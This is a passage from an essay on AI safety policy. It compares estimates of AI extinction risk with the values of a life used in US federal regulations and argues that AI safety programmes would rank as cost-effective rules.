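In the bottom right-hand corner, even a government certain of extinction could refuse the programme without contradicting itself. Low spending on AI safety is weak evidence that officials doubt the danger of AI, just as the missed screenings are weak evidence that American health officials doubted the existence of sickle cell disease.

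However, the variation in the price put on a life does not fully explain why a government would refuse the programme. If the programme would remove a tenth of the risk, a government that put the risk at 10 percent could consistently refuse it only by valuing a life at less than about $300. No federal rule in Morrall's table implies a value anywhere near that low.

### Which standard AI should meet

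At the risks company leaders have stated, it hardly matters which of the government's values of life is applied to AI. Lowering the risk of extinction by one percentage point saves 3.4 million American lives in expectation, which is worth $34 trillion at $10 million per life and $340 billion at $100,000. A minister or developer might argue that AI can't be breaking the government's standard if the government has no consistent one, but this would be persuasive only if AI passed some of the existing standards and failed others.

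The choice of value per life matters much more at the low estimate that Véliz cites, 0.38 percent by 2100. Spread evenly, that is about 17,000 expected American deaths a year. A programme that removed a tenth of this risk would be worth $17 billion a year at $10 million per life, but only $170 million at $100,000. If it cost $1 billion a year, whether it was worth funding would depend on which value the government used.

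The reasons for paying more to save some lives than others support a strict standard for AI. AI developers impose the risk on people who have not agreed to it, including children, and the danger is unfamiliar, poorly understood and widely dreaded. Anyone who defends the high cost of cancer rules on these grounds should want AI held to at least the same standard. The legal reason is an exception, because Congress has not passed a statute that demands near-absolute protection from AI, though it could.

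Even a government that wanted only to save the most lives for its money would have reason to consider AI safety. Shulman and Thornley's programme against AI disasters, pandemics and nuclear war would save lives at about $1.2 million each, or roughly $400,000 in 1984 dollars. It would rank among the ten cheapest rules per life saved in Morrall's table. Discounting would not move it far down the list, because the feared deaths are years away rather than decades. Even at Morrall's 10 percent discount rate, preventing a death ten years from now counts for almost two-fifths as much as preventing one today. An official who doubts that the programme would work as well as Shulman and Thornley expect can pay for smaller trials first, as she would for an untested drug.
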